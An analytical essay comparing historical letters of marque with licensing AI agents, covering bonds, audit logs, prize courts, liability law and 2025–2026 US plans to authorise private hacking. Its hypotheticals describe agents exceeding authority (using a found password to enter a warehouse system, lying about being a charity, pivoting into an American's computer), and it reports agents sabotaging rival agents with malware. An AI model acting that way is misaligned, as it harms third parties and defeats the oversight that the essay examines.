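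Anderson and Gifford (1991), in *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power*, go further and deny that privateering failed. They say in their conclusion, which the blogger Matt (2010) reposted in *Letter Of Marque*, that privateering cost governments little and sometimes brought in revenue. They blame its end partly on naval officials who saw privateers as competitors for money. If they are right, the abolition of 1856 is weak evidence against licensing. But their argument does not explain why Lynch struggled in the 1670s, when he had two frigates and almost no naval bureaucracy.

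Profit was also a less reliable incentive than this suggests. Bainbridge (2025), in *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations*, cites an estimate that 73 per cent of the privateers commissioned in 1812 made no profit. The then Treasury Secretary compared the business to a lottery. In 1814 New York tried to attract more investors by limiting their liability for a privateering company's debts, but this also gave them less to lose if a captain was reckless.

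An AI agent would meet some of the economists' conditions. Its licence would be valuable if shops and banks refused to deal with unlicensed agents, just as an American captain needed a commission to sell his prizes. It can also leave a far more complete record than a ship could. But it owns nothing that a court could take and has no use for a share of the profits, so the bond and the rewards would have to apply to the company behind it.

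The result must also be easy to judge. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, who want the American military to consider bonds for its contractors, admit that contracts work badly when quality is important but hard to measure. Privateering met this condition because an auction settled what a captured ship was worth. Buying supplies is also easy to judge, since the licensor can compare the price and the delivery with the order. A purchasing agent is therefore a favourable test of the model.

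### A licence for a purchasing agent

Suppose a joinery firm hires a software company's AI agent to buy supplies. South and colleagues sketch a web-browsing agent's licence, with approved sites, a spending limit, an expiry date and logs. The invented licence below adds a bond and an independent reviewer.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Identity | One named agent, which the software company runs for the joinery firm |
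| Scope | Timber, fittings and packaging from four approved suppliers |
| Limit | £2,000 an order and £10,000 a month |
| Bond | £5,000 from the software company, which a bank holds |
| Log | Every message, order and payment, with a copy for the reviewer |
| Reviewer | An outside accountant, who hears complaints from the firm or a supplier for 14 days after delivery |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if the firm revokes the licence |

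This catches the simplest errors before any money moves. If the agent orders £2,600 of oak, the supplier's website checks the order against the limit and rejects it. It also rejects an order placed on 1 October, or one from a different agent using a copy of the licence. If a supplier doesn't check, the joinery firm may still have to pay, because the law can hold a principal to a deal that a reasonable outsider thought the agent had authority to make. The firm could not easily blame the software either. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information from its chatbot, but South and colleagues report that it lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems.

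The monthly limit is harder to enforce. Say the agent has spent £9,000 and sends £800 orders to two suppliers at the same moment. Each supplier sees £1,000 left and accepts, and the total reaches £10,600. A single payment service could prevent this by approving orders one at a time, an arrangement that Bounded Agents assumes.

Other problems fall outside the written terms. The agent might send a supplier the drawings for a client's house to get a quotation. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to share it, but this licence lists only goods, suppliers and sums. An order placed on 29 September might still be unpaid after the licence expires.

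An approved action can also give the agent resources that nobody considered when the firm signed the licence. For example, a supplier might respond to an order by opening a trade account with £5,000 of credit. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate check before the agent can use what it has received. Morgan's licence had a similar gap, since he could take ships and commission new captains as he went. A firm could add rules for drawings and credit, but only if it foresaw the need for them.

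The agent may also buy badly without breaking any term of its licence, for example by ordering 400 hinges of the wrong size from an approved supplier for £900.

### Audit logs and prize courts

Privateers had logs as well as prize courts, so the essay's claim that "the prize court is the audit trail" is historically wrong. The Admiralty made captains keep a journal. Congress required strict logs too, according to Still (2012), in *Resurrecting Letters of Marque and Reprisal to Address Modern Threats*. An audit log is the modern version of that journal. It may be much more reliable, especially if the software makes later changes visible, but it is still evidence for somebody else to judge.

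Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells a timber merchant that the joinery firm is a charity and gets £300 off a £1,500 order. The log records the message and the lower price. The merchant is on the approved list and the order is under the limit, so an automatic check finds nothing wrong. The joinery firm has gained £300 and has little reason to complain. Only the merchant has lost money, and the log can help him only if he can take his complaint to somebody with the power to decide it.

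A prize court could reverse a privateer's capture. The American law of 1812, which Tabarrok quotes in *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers*, allowed the court to return a captured ship and award damages. The Supreme Court had earlier held, in a case that Still quotes, that whoever commissions privateers must have the authority of examining their conduct and "confirming or annulling" what they had done. A log can provide evidence for that decision, but someone with the authority must still make it.

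The power to refuse title also brought captains to court, since they needed its approval to sell their prizes. The joinery firm's licence could copy this by having the payment service treat each purchase as provisional until the 14 days are up. The accountant could then cancel the timber order or make the firm pay the missing £300. He would need to be independent of both companies, unlike James Modyford, who profited from the prizes he judged.

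Logs have a clear advantage because they can cover everything an agent does. Leeson and Nowrasteh report that fewer than a third of American prize crews reached port in the War of 1812, so the courts never saw many of the captures. A reviewer can also use a log to check how an agent behaved before. In 1805 a British judge refused to condemn a ship called the *Anna* because her captor, the *Minerva*, had earlier left Spanish prisoners on an uninhabited island near the mouth of the Mississippi. With a complete log, the accountant could look for other suppliers who had heard the story about the charity.

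The provisional sale works because the merchant can take back his timber, but no reviewer can make a supplier forget a client's drawings. The Bull Moose Project's *Modernizing Prize Courts for Letters of Marque in the United States* favours reviving the licences but accepts that the handling of prize cases needs rethinking before anyone extends them to cyberspace. Prize courts ruled only after a capture, so actions that nobody can reverse need a different check, made before the agent acts.

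## The case against the model

Critics of letters of marque as a model for licensing AI agents disagree about whether the comparison holds. Some accept it and take it as a warning. They argue that self-funded private forces come to put profit first and leave the state to answer for the harm. Others reject the comparison because a privateer was a person with property, a reputation and a life to lose, whereas an AI agent is software that its operator can copy, alter and run in thousands of instances.

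### Private force and public blame

The writers who give this warning had human contractors in mind. Neal (2025) wrote *Pirates, Privateers, and Cartels* in response to American politicians who wanted to license private attacks on drug cartels, and his modern examples are security companies. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, hired by the United States government in Iraq, killed civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Washington struggled to restrain its contractors while the Iraqi authorities demanded accountability for the deaths. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, fought abroad with Moscow's approval and sought control of natural resources. Governments usually have contracts with such companies, which should give them some control. Neal thinks letters of marque would work worse because a government that issues them deliberately gives up that control.

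The Blackwater killings support only half of this argument. They suggest that a government gets the blame for violence it has delegated, but they are poor evidence that profit corrupts, because the company worked for a fee and its guards had nothing obvious to gain from the shooting.

Neal's historical example also conflicts with another of his claims. He writes that after the War of 1812 Congress licensed private captains to hunt pirates in the Caribbean, and that many of them attacked neutral and even American ships or took bribes from smugglers. In his account, piracy fell sharply only after the navy formed a squadron to fight it in 1822. But he also states that the United States last formally used letters of marque in the War of 1812. He may be thinking of the privateers who sailed from American ports for the rebels in Spanish America, although they presumably held commissions from the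 rebels rather than from Congress. Jamaica better supports the warning that licensors can lose control, since Charles II had to arrest the island's governor to satisfy Spain after the Panama raid.

Neal would still reward private parties but would not let them use force. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help. The State Department offers up to $25 million for information that leads to the arrest of drug traffickers, and has paid out more than $135 million. In both cases, officials decide whom to investigate and arrest. A government could likewise pay a company for evidence of fraud that its AI agents find, and leave any seizure to the police.

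A Lawfare article on privateering in cyberspace, reposted on Oxford's politics blog, makes the diplomatic case against the model. It also concerns people, namely hackers and the companies that would hire them. Suppose a government authorises Corporation A to investigate Corporation X in another country, and Corporation A also finds and uses valuable information about Corporation Y. If the foreign government traces the intrusion, it will struggle to tell whether the contractor was collecting evidence or working for American intelligence, so it may assume the worst and retaliate.

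The hackers would also be breaking the other country's laws. They might have to avoid travelling there, and their employer's property there would be at risk. The foreign government could license its own companies to strike back, and it would decide whether their grievances were genuine. The Lawfare article adds that privateering historically suited weaker powers, because the strongest had the most trade to lose. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister at the time of the Declaration of Paris, called the practice "the least useful to the Power which has the largest War Navy". The United States may not be as dominant now as Britain was then, but it has a great deal of commerce that licensed hackers could attack.

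The best reply is a narrower licence. Dave Aitel, a security researcher whose proposal the Lawfare article discusses, would let private hackers only gather evidence about breaches that companies had already suffered, under strict government supervision. This would take away most of the prize and come close to the earliest letters of marque, which let a merchant recover only his loss. Aitel accepts that other countries could license their companies against American ones on the same terms. The article doubts that strict controls would hold in countries where the courts cannot check the government.

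Much of this warning applies only when the work is an attack on foreigners. A purchasing agent that orders hinges from an approved supplier gives nobody a reason for reprisals. But Corporation A's temptation could easily arise in ordinary business, since an agent with access to a supplier's records may find something its operator can sell. The operator would then be the one drawn towards profit. It is much harder to say whether the agent would seek profit of its own accord, because the warning is based on the behaviour of people who wanted money.

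### Copies and swarms

The objection from identity starts with the practical difficulty of finding out which AI did what. In *How to Count AIs*, published by the Institute for Law and AI in March 2026, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one or more of the agents used default passwords to connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

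Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each act to a human principal, the person or company the AI was working for, much as banks check who their customers are. Thick identity means sorting the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with a consistent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose behaviour the law is meant to change.

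The argument for thick identity uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and do not mind which of them succeeds, Anna can confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law has to treat them as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second. It is hard to know which situation applies to AI systems. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and models from rival companies may work together towards a shared goal.

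A privateer remained the same person after a raid, so a king could punish him for it and he could remember the punishment. Henry Morgan sacked Panama, was arrested by Charles II in 1672, and later returned to Jamaica. An AI agent may have stopped running before anyone notices the damage. Its developer may also have changed the model since, so a good record under last year's version is an uncertain guide to this year's. If a licensor bans one copy, its operator can start an identical one under another name.

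This objection is much stronger against licensing the agent itself than against licensing the company that runs it. A developer that authorises a particular agent is licensing something that may not exist a week later. A company licensed by a state keeps its name and assets whichever copies it uses, just as a Baltimore shipowner remained liable when he changed his crew. Thin identity is enough for licensing companies. Arbel and colleagues themselves say that a licensing system for agents in finance, medicine or cybersecurity would depend on it, because customers would need to trace an agent to a licensed provider.

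But they do not think that holding people responsible will be enough. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop, and it needs to, because the worker knew what he was planning and his managers may have had no way to find out. The owners of AI agents may take every reasonable care and still fail to predict what the agents will do. The owners may also live abroad or have no money.

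### A company run by AI agents

The most developed reply to the identity objection would give the agents something to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", with named human owners but AI managers. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. The AI in charge would hold a secret digital key and could issue other agents more limited keys, which would work much like delegation tokens. Banks and shops would check the keys against a public register. Anything an agent did with a valid key would count as the company's act, and the company could not plead that a subordinate had exceeded its orders.

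If the A-corp harmed someone, the court would take damages from its assets. AI agents need money to buy the computing power they run on. The paper therefore predicts that the agent in charge would share its authority only with agents it trusts to pursue the same goals, since it could lose everything by choosing badly. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so nobody would need to count the copies inside.

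This would restore much of what made a privateer punishable. It assumes that AI agents respond to the threat of losing money, and the paper's evidence for this is an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties. Bankruptcy also takes time to weed out bad companies, and some will go bankrupt only after harming other people.

The owners may not have enough at stake either. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, so an owner would normally lose no more than his investment. New York's privateering companies had the same weakness in 1814. An owner could also spread risky work across several poorly funded A-corps. Arbel and colleagues rely on registration costs to discourage this, and on courts to make owners pay personally when they have underfunded a company or used it to hide fraud.

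*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Privateers had the same conflict when they released enemy ships for ransom.

### An agent that harms a stranger

Lawyers already have several ways to deal with harm done by a representative or a machine, and none of them requires a letter of marque. Suppose the joinery firm in the earlier example tells its purchasing agent that a load of oak is urgent. The agent is authorised only to order from four approved suppliers. It discovers that the oak is stuck in a queue at a shared warehouse, finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the warehouse's booking system and moves the oak to the front. A fishmonger's pallet has to wait outside the cold store, and £4,000 worth of fish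 spoils. The fishmonger has never dealt with the joinery firm or with the software company that runs its agent.

If a human clerk had done this, the first question in agency law would be what authority he had. A principal is responsible for a wrong that he authorised or later approved, and authority can be implied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He pays $150 for a courier when another service would have cost $75. His employer had stressed the urgency and set no limit, so he could reasonably believe he was allowed to spend the money. A clerk could hardly believe the same about using somebody else's password. The joinery firm might therefore escape liability on this ground, and the fishmonger could sue the clerk, whereas he cannot sue the software.

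Kolt uses agency law as a guide to this problem without applying it directly to AI. He finds weaknesses in each of the usual ways of controlling a human agent. Rewards and penalties work on self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. They also address motives, while AI agents often do harm because they are not competent enough for an unfamiliar task. People cannot watch everything a fast agent does without losing the benefit of using it, and a second AI that monitors the first may have the same faults. It is not obvious how fines, prison or disgrace would deter software.

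He would therefore make people and companies liable. American agency law already holds a principal responsible for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. To divide the liability, a court would consider who could have prevented the harm and who could afford to put it right. The software company would probably pay for the fish, because it knew much more than the joinery firm about how the agent worked and could have tested it and blocked it from using passwords it came across.

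This approach avoids a problem in ordinary agency law, where a principal who exercises less control may also bear less liability, so a company could benefit from leaving its agents unsupervised. Governor Modyford made a similar defence when he claimed that the privateers would have ignored a recall.

Kolt is less sure what to do about harm that nobody could have foreseen, which agency law normally excuses. If courts apply that rule to AI agents, the companies that sell them could use the agents' unpredictability as a defence. The software company would struggle to use that defence here, because it could have foreseen that an agent able to read a firm's email would sooner or later find a password.

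Riedl and Desai are more concerned with whom the agent serves. In one of their examples, a buyer asks a shopping agent for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at the higher price because the platform running the agent has a deal with the seller. The price is within the buyer's limit, so he suspects nothing. A human agent who did this would have broken his duty of loyalty, but in its published rules of February 2025, OpenAI told its models to put a platform's instructions ahead of a user's. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user within the law, and to disclose whom they represent.

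Making the agent more loyal would not have saved the fish, because it was already serving the joinery firm faithfully. Disclosure would have helped. If the agent had logged in under the firm's name, the warehouse could have refused it access, or at least told the fishmonger whom to sue.

In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They would rely on training and on the interfaces through which computer systems deal with each other, rather than on penalties. These interfaces can require proof of identity and payment before accepting a request. This works well for online shopping, where a bank can also reverse a mistaken purchase, but it would have failed at the warehouse because the password was genuine.

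The fishmonger's simplest claim is probably in negligence. He would have to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his loss. He could sue the software company for failing to restrict the agent, and perhaps the supplier for sending its password by email. He would find it hard to prove his case because the companies he was suing would hold most of the records.

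Judges would also have to decide how much care to expect. Kolt points out that agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care. A similar rule for AI might discourage the largest developers from building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller companies that would do it less safely.

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was, so the fishmonger would have to prove a defect but not carelessness. The developer could blame how the software company had set up the agent, and the software company could blame the joinery firm for giving the agent access to old emails. The law also varies from place to place. The European Union's 2024 directive counts software as a product but does not cover property used only for business, so it would not help a fishmonger who had lost his stock.

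An A-corp might not help him much either. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposed rules, an A-corp acts when an agent uses the A-corp's key, but this agent used a supplier's password. Investigators would have to use other records to link the agent's actions to the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers are especially vulnerable, since a pedestrian, for example, cannot choose which AI-driven car will hit him. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require AI agents to deal with the public through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

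### What a licence would add

The joinery firm's invented licence included a £5,000 bond from the software company, which would cover the fish. The licence also makes the breach easy to prove, because it names four suppliers, the warehouse is not one of them, and the log should show the agent signing in there. If the bond is payable for any breach that causes a loss, the fishmonger does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. He can also collect if the software company has gone bankrupt, because a bank holds the money.

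The licence lets only the joinery firm and its suppliers complain to the reviewer, and only for 14 days after a delivery, so the fishmonger could not complain at all. Strangers had more recourse in Jamaica in 1670, when Van Ducker, the Dutch captain whom Harmanson had robbed, was able to sue Harmanson's security. A licence meant to protect strangers has to let them claim and give them time to discover who harmed them.

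A government could achieve part of what licensing does by making companies insure their AI agents, as drivers insure their cars. Insurance could also cover a loss much larger than the bond. A licence goes further because the licensor can examine a company before its agents start work and refuse permission. Negligence and product liability usually apply only after somebody has suffered a loss.

A regulator's approval could protect the software company as a commission protected a privateer, and the fishmonger would then be worse off than with no licence. To prevent this, the law would have to rule out the licence as a defence to a negligence claim. Then, if the agent spoiled £50,000 worth of fish, the fishmonger could take the £5,000 from the bank and sue the software company for the rest.

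## American plans to authorise private hacking, 2025–2026

The United States plans to license private hackers but has not settled how far a licence should protect its holder. In August 2026 President Trump ordered two departments to set up a programme for private companies to hack foreign criminals. A month earlier Senator Mike Lee of Utah had introduced a bill to revive the letter of marque by name for similar work. Both plans authorise companies, and the bill would also authorise individuals. Neither authorises AI agents, but a company could use them under its own licence.

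### The bills in Congress

Two narrower proposals came first. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to let the President license private action against foreign scam centres, the compounds from which gangs defraud people online. That December Lee introduced another to let private citizens and groups fight drug cartels on land and sea, according to his office's announcement of his later hacking bill, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026).

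Lee introduced the later bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 15 July 2026, and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a House version. The Senate bill would let the President commission as many people and companies as he thought necessary. They could collect intelligence, seize cryptocurrency, use malware and destroy networks, as long as the target's property was outside the United States.

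The target would have to be a "designated cyberthreat", meaning a foreign person or group that the President has identified as responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, or as sponsoring them, and that appears in a public registry. The bill is more exact than Morgan's commission, which named a whole nation as the enemy. But it does not exclude foreign governments, and Lee promised raids on "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign adversaries".

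The President would have to take a bond from every licensee and would set the amount. A licensee who broke the terms would forfeit some or all of it. Licensees would have to keep a log of their activities and seizures for at least five years, but the bill does not require them to send it to anyone. The bill sets no expiry date for a letter and lets the President decide whether to issue rules on who qualifies. If Congress also passed a law for traditional letters of marque, such as Lee's cartel bill, the President could let the same licensees operate at sea, on land, in the air or in space.

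Lee described the reward as "splitting the profits with the federal government", but the text is much less clear. Suppose a licensee recovers $1 million in cryptocurrency from a gang. One clause lets the President take up to 15 per cent, or $150,000, to pay for bounties, which seems to leave the licensee with $850,000. Another lets him spend recovered funds on bounties for licensees and on rewards of up to 5 per cent for informants. Any unspent money goes to the Crime Victims Fund, a federal fund for crime victims in general. If that clause covers the whole million, the licensee gets only the bounty the President chooses to offer.

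The bill includes no procedure for the gang's victims to claim their money from either pot, although one of its purposes is to return stolen funds to American victims. A prize court could settle such claims, but the bill does not create one. The lack of a court matters most to innocent owners. Suppose the gang kept its stolen coins in an account that also held an honest Lisbon trader's savings, and the licensee took everything. In 1812 a neutral merchant could have asked an American judge to return his goods. The trader would have no such hearing, and the bill bars lawsuits in any court over acts that the letter "expressly authorized". He could sue in the United States only if he showed that the seizure went beyond the letter. A Portuguese court might ignore the American bar, but the licensee might have no assets in Portugal to seize.

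The bill was "going nowhere" by the time the White House acted in August (Hardy 2026, *Missed the Marque*).

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to run a programme through an existing body, the National Coordination Center. The White House did not ask Congress for letters of marque. Each department appoints one of the two directors. Companies that pass the vetting and sign a contract with one of the departments can break into foreign criminals' computers to spy on them or to disrupt or destroy their systems.

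The companies propose the operations. Other agencies check that a proposal will not interfere with their own work, and the directors must approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the memorandum leaves open whether anybody else could approve such an operation.

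A company that discovers it has exceeded its approved limits, for instance by mistakenly entering an American's computer, must stop the operation, limit its use of what it collected, and immediately tell the Center, which informs the Justice Department. The directors will evaluate each company at least once a year. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, treats this bond as compulsory, but the memo leaves that decision to the departments.

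The memorandum offers companies no share of what they recover and mentions no other payment. Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to address payment in later contracts, because federal law generally stops officials from accepting free services. Companies may also sign commercial agreements with other businesses and receive information from them about threats. A bank that had lost money to a gang could perhaps pay for an operation through such an agreement, but the memorandum refers only to information.

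The programme's legal basis is an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, for lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum treats work by a company under close government supervision as covered, but Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption extends to private companies.

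It also gives companies no immunity from state or foreign law. They might share the government's immunity from some lawsuits, but the Supreme Court recently ruled, in a case involving the contractor Fluor, that this immunity does not cover conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, calls the programme "a bad idea" in WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, partly because it does not deal with the legal trouble companies could face after hacking a foreign organisation.

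The directors had until 11 October to write the detailed procedures. On 30 September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still publicly defending the programme, arguing that all Americans would benefit if businesses helped to deter cybercrime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was moving to fill the leading posts and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies.

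By early December no one had publicly reported that the directors had issued the procedures or that any company had joined. Some of this may have happened in secret, since The Straits Times' *US takes risky bet on private ‘pirates’ to combat cybercrime* (2026) notes that parts of the programme will stay classified. The directors' first progress report is due by 8 February 2027, but under the memorandum it goes only to two White House officials.

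### The two plans and Morgan's commission

| | Morgan's commission, 1670 | Lee's bill, July 2026 | Memorandum, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The Spanish, including any place where Morgan heard they had stores or troops for the war | Foreign people and groups that the President puts on a public list | Foreign criminal groups that are not part of a government or wholly under its direction |
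| Approval | One commission for the whole expedition | A letter for specified operations, with no separate approval of each | Written approval of every operation |
| Bond | None mentioned for Morgan; £1,000 from each captain he commissioned | Compulsory; the President sets the amount | Optional; at least $1 million |
| Reward | The plunder, less the tenths and fifteenths | Bounties, and possibly a share of recovered assets | None stated |
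| Review | The governor, and a court under his brother | A log that the licensee keeps for five years; no court | Yearly evaluation by the directors |
| Immunity | Protection from a charge of piracy if he kept to its terms | No lawsuits over expressly authorised acts | None stated; relies on an untested exemption |

Lee's bill would improve on Morgan's terms by requiring a bond and a list of targets, but it has no equivalent of the American prize courts of 1812. The memorandum gives officials far more control than Governor Modyford had, because a company cannot choose its own target partway through an operation, as Morgan did with Panama. It does this partly by leaving out the prize, so it resembles an ordinary government contract more than a letter of marque. Hardy likewise calls it a privateer programme "without the privateering".

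### The dispute over the memorandum

The case for the programme is that the government cannot deal with all the criminals. Americans lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, by the White House's count. Uren argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command have other priorities, so hundreds of gangs operate unopposed. He calls the memorandum "unexpectedly measured" because of the vetting and prior approval.

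Hardy accepts that more capacity is needed but doubts that this programme will provide it. He argues that it exposes companies to serious legal risks and gives them no apparent financial incentive. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) also expects the executives of large companies to stay away while the risks are so poorly defined. Some of the strongest candidates have other ways to fight criminals. Microsoft, for example, already has a unit that dismantles their infrastructure by legal means. Cooper and Chertoff think the likeliest recruits are defence and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialise in hacking. Even Uren, who supports the plan, asks who will pay for it.

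Nikita Shah and Emily Harding take a position between Uren's and Hardy's in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They would start with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and ask Congress to give companies blanket legal protection for the first year. This protection would attract companies, but if it covered mistakes as well as approved acts, it would also remove much of their reason to be careful.

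Their main practical worry is the choice of targets. Some Russian gangs work closely with the state, and some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. Separating criminals from state agents could take months, and the chance to act may have passed by then. They therefore want the government to give companies a list of permitted targets, which would bring the programme closer to Lee's public registry.

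The memorandum excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that gets some money or a few orders from Moscow would still be a permitted target, and Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the administration may even want to attack such proxies. Shah and Harding read the exclusion too broadly, as forbidding operations against state-associated groups. So does Hardy, who complains that it excludes the state-linked hackers who do the most damage.

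This assumption could reward ignorance. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer told CyberScoop that it encourages people "to know as little as possible" about a target so that officials can approve the operation. Morgan's captains had prisoners' testimony to cite when they chose Panama, but a company would need no evidence that a gang was independent of its government. US intelligence agencies review the proposals, so they should catch some mistakes. They may also have to do most of the work of identifying targets. Jason Kikta, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, calls it "farcical" to think that companies could trace attackers better than the National Security Agency can.

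Uren thinks fears of retaliation are overblown. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them. But a company is easier to hurt than a government. Shah and Harding report that companies particularly fear revenge by drug cartels, which might not be deterred by the diplomatic and military risks that restrain a state.

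The remaining disagreement is about who should oversee the companies. CEPA, a research institute on European and American security, welcomes the memorandum because it uses private skills while keeping authority and accountability public. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, objects that the memorandum recreates the licence, rules and bond of a letter of marque without going to Congress. The requirement for written approval keeps authority public, but accountability is harder to see when parts of the rules are secret and the yearly report goes to two officials. Uren also wants more oversight of the results and funding.

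### When the company uses an AI agent

Two weeks after the memorandum, Bearman (2026) argued in *AI-Cyber Operations* that government and industry must create safeguards if the United States is to lead in this kind of AI. Neither plan contains safeguards specific to agents. The memorandum mentions automation only as a way for the government to run the programme more efficiently.

Suppose the directors approve an operation against a ransomware gang. The company may enter one server that the gang rents in Romania, copy the keys that unlock victims' files and delete the gang's software. The server also contains a password for a second machine. A human team following the approved plan would have to stop and ask for permission to use it, but an AI agent trying to recover the keys might log in within seconds. The second machine turns out to be an Ohio dentist's computer that the gang had hijacked.

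The company's duty to stop begins when it "discovers" that it has exceeded its limits. If nobody is watching the agent, that could be hours later, after the agent has used the dentist's machine to reach several others. People make mistakes like this too, but usually more slowly and with colleagues who may notice.

If the directors approve only the goal, the agent chooses its own methods, much as Morgan did under Modyford. If they approve every step, the agent has to wait for officials each time it finds something new. Lee's bill notes that thieves can launder and cash out stolen funds within hours, so victims could lose their money during the wait.

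A compromise would be to approve a list of machines and actions, and to make the company route everything the agent does through software that blocks anything not on the list. South and colleagues propose this method for keeping an agent out of forbidden folders. It offers weaker protection here because a shop can check a purchasing agent's permissions before accepting an order, but a hacked server makes no such check, so the company's own software would be the only barrier. The list could also be wrong, since gangs move between machines and several customers may share one server.

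The company could also lose its legal protection if an agent took an unplanned step. Cooper and Chertoff warn that agents bypassing their limits or human oversight would "by definition" be acting outside government supervision. The exemption from the hacking law depends on that supervision, so the company could be liable for the intrusion in Ohio even though the directors had approved the one in Romania.

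Lee's bill would give companies a reason to ask for vaguely worded letters. The bill lets the President authorise "all means reasonably necessary", and a letter in those words might cover nearly anything a company's AI agent did. If the letter instead listed the permitted steps, its immunity would not cover a step that the agent improvised. The bill also forbids operations against Americans only if the licensee conducts them "knowingly". If the agent's log showed that a target machine was in Ohio, but no employee had read the log, a court would have to decide whether the company knew. A company might therefore lower its risk of penalties by reading its logs less often.

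The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* warns that AI can speed up an attack but may behave unpredictably or use heavy-handed methods that are easy to detect. Agents may also get in each other's way. Uren reports an Anthropic finding that AI agents given the same task consistently fought over it. They locked each other's accounts and released self-copying malware, and the newer models won by cutting off their rivals first and then negotiating truces. Two licensed companies could easily send agents after the same gang. Officials checking for conflicts would see only the servers named in the two proposals, and the agents might meet on a server that neither company had listed.

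## Whether a bond or a share of the profit can restrain an AI agent

A company that joins the American hacking programme may have to post a bond of at least $1 million. Admirers of the 1812 licences expect such a bond to make the company careful with its AI agents, as it made shipowners careful about their captains. Critics such as Kolt doubt that money can deter software, which has none to lose. These views are partly compatible, because the bond gives the company a reason to be careful, but the agent chooses the next step. They disagree about how much the company's caution affects the agent's choices.

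### When a bond deters

A company that thinks only about money will keep to its terms if

q × (B + L) > g

Here q is the chance that the licensor catches and penalises a breach, B is the bond, L is the value of the future licences the company would lose, and g is what it gains from the breach. The left side is the average cost of a breach to the company.

Suppose the licensor penalises one breach in five, the bond is $1 million, and the company expects no further licences. A breach then costs the company an average of 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, so the bond deters only breaches worth less than that. If the company also stood to lose future licences worth $2 million, breaches worth less than $600,000 would be deterred. To deter a breach worth $1 million at the same odds, the bond and the future licences together would have to be worth more than $5 million.

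Catching more breaches works as well as a bigger bond. If good logs raised q from 0.2 to 0.8, the original $1 million bond would deter gains of up to $800,000. With q still at 0.2, deterring the same gains would take a $4 million bond, which few small companies could raise.

The formula assumes that the company keeps its gains even when the licensor catches it. If a court takes those gains away, the company profits only when it is not caught, and the condition becomes q × (B + L) > (1 − q) × g. In the first example, the ceiling rises from $200,000 to $250,000. Prize courts took away gains in this way when they refused to let a captain keep a captured ship.

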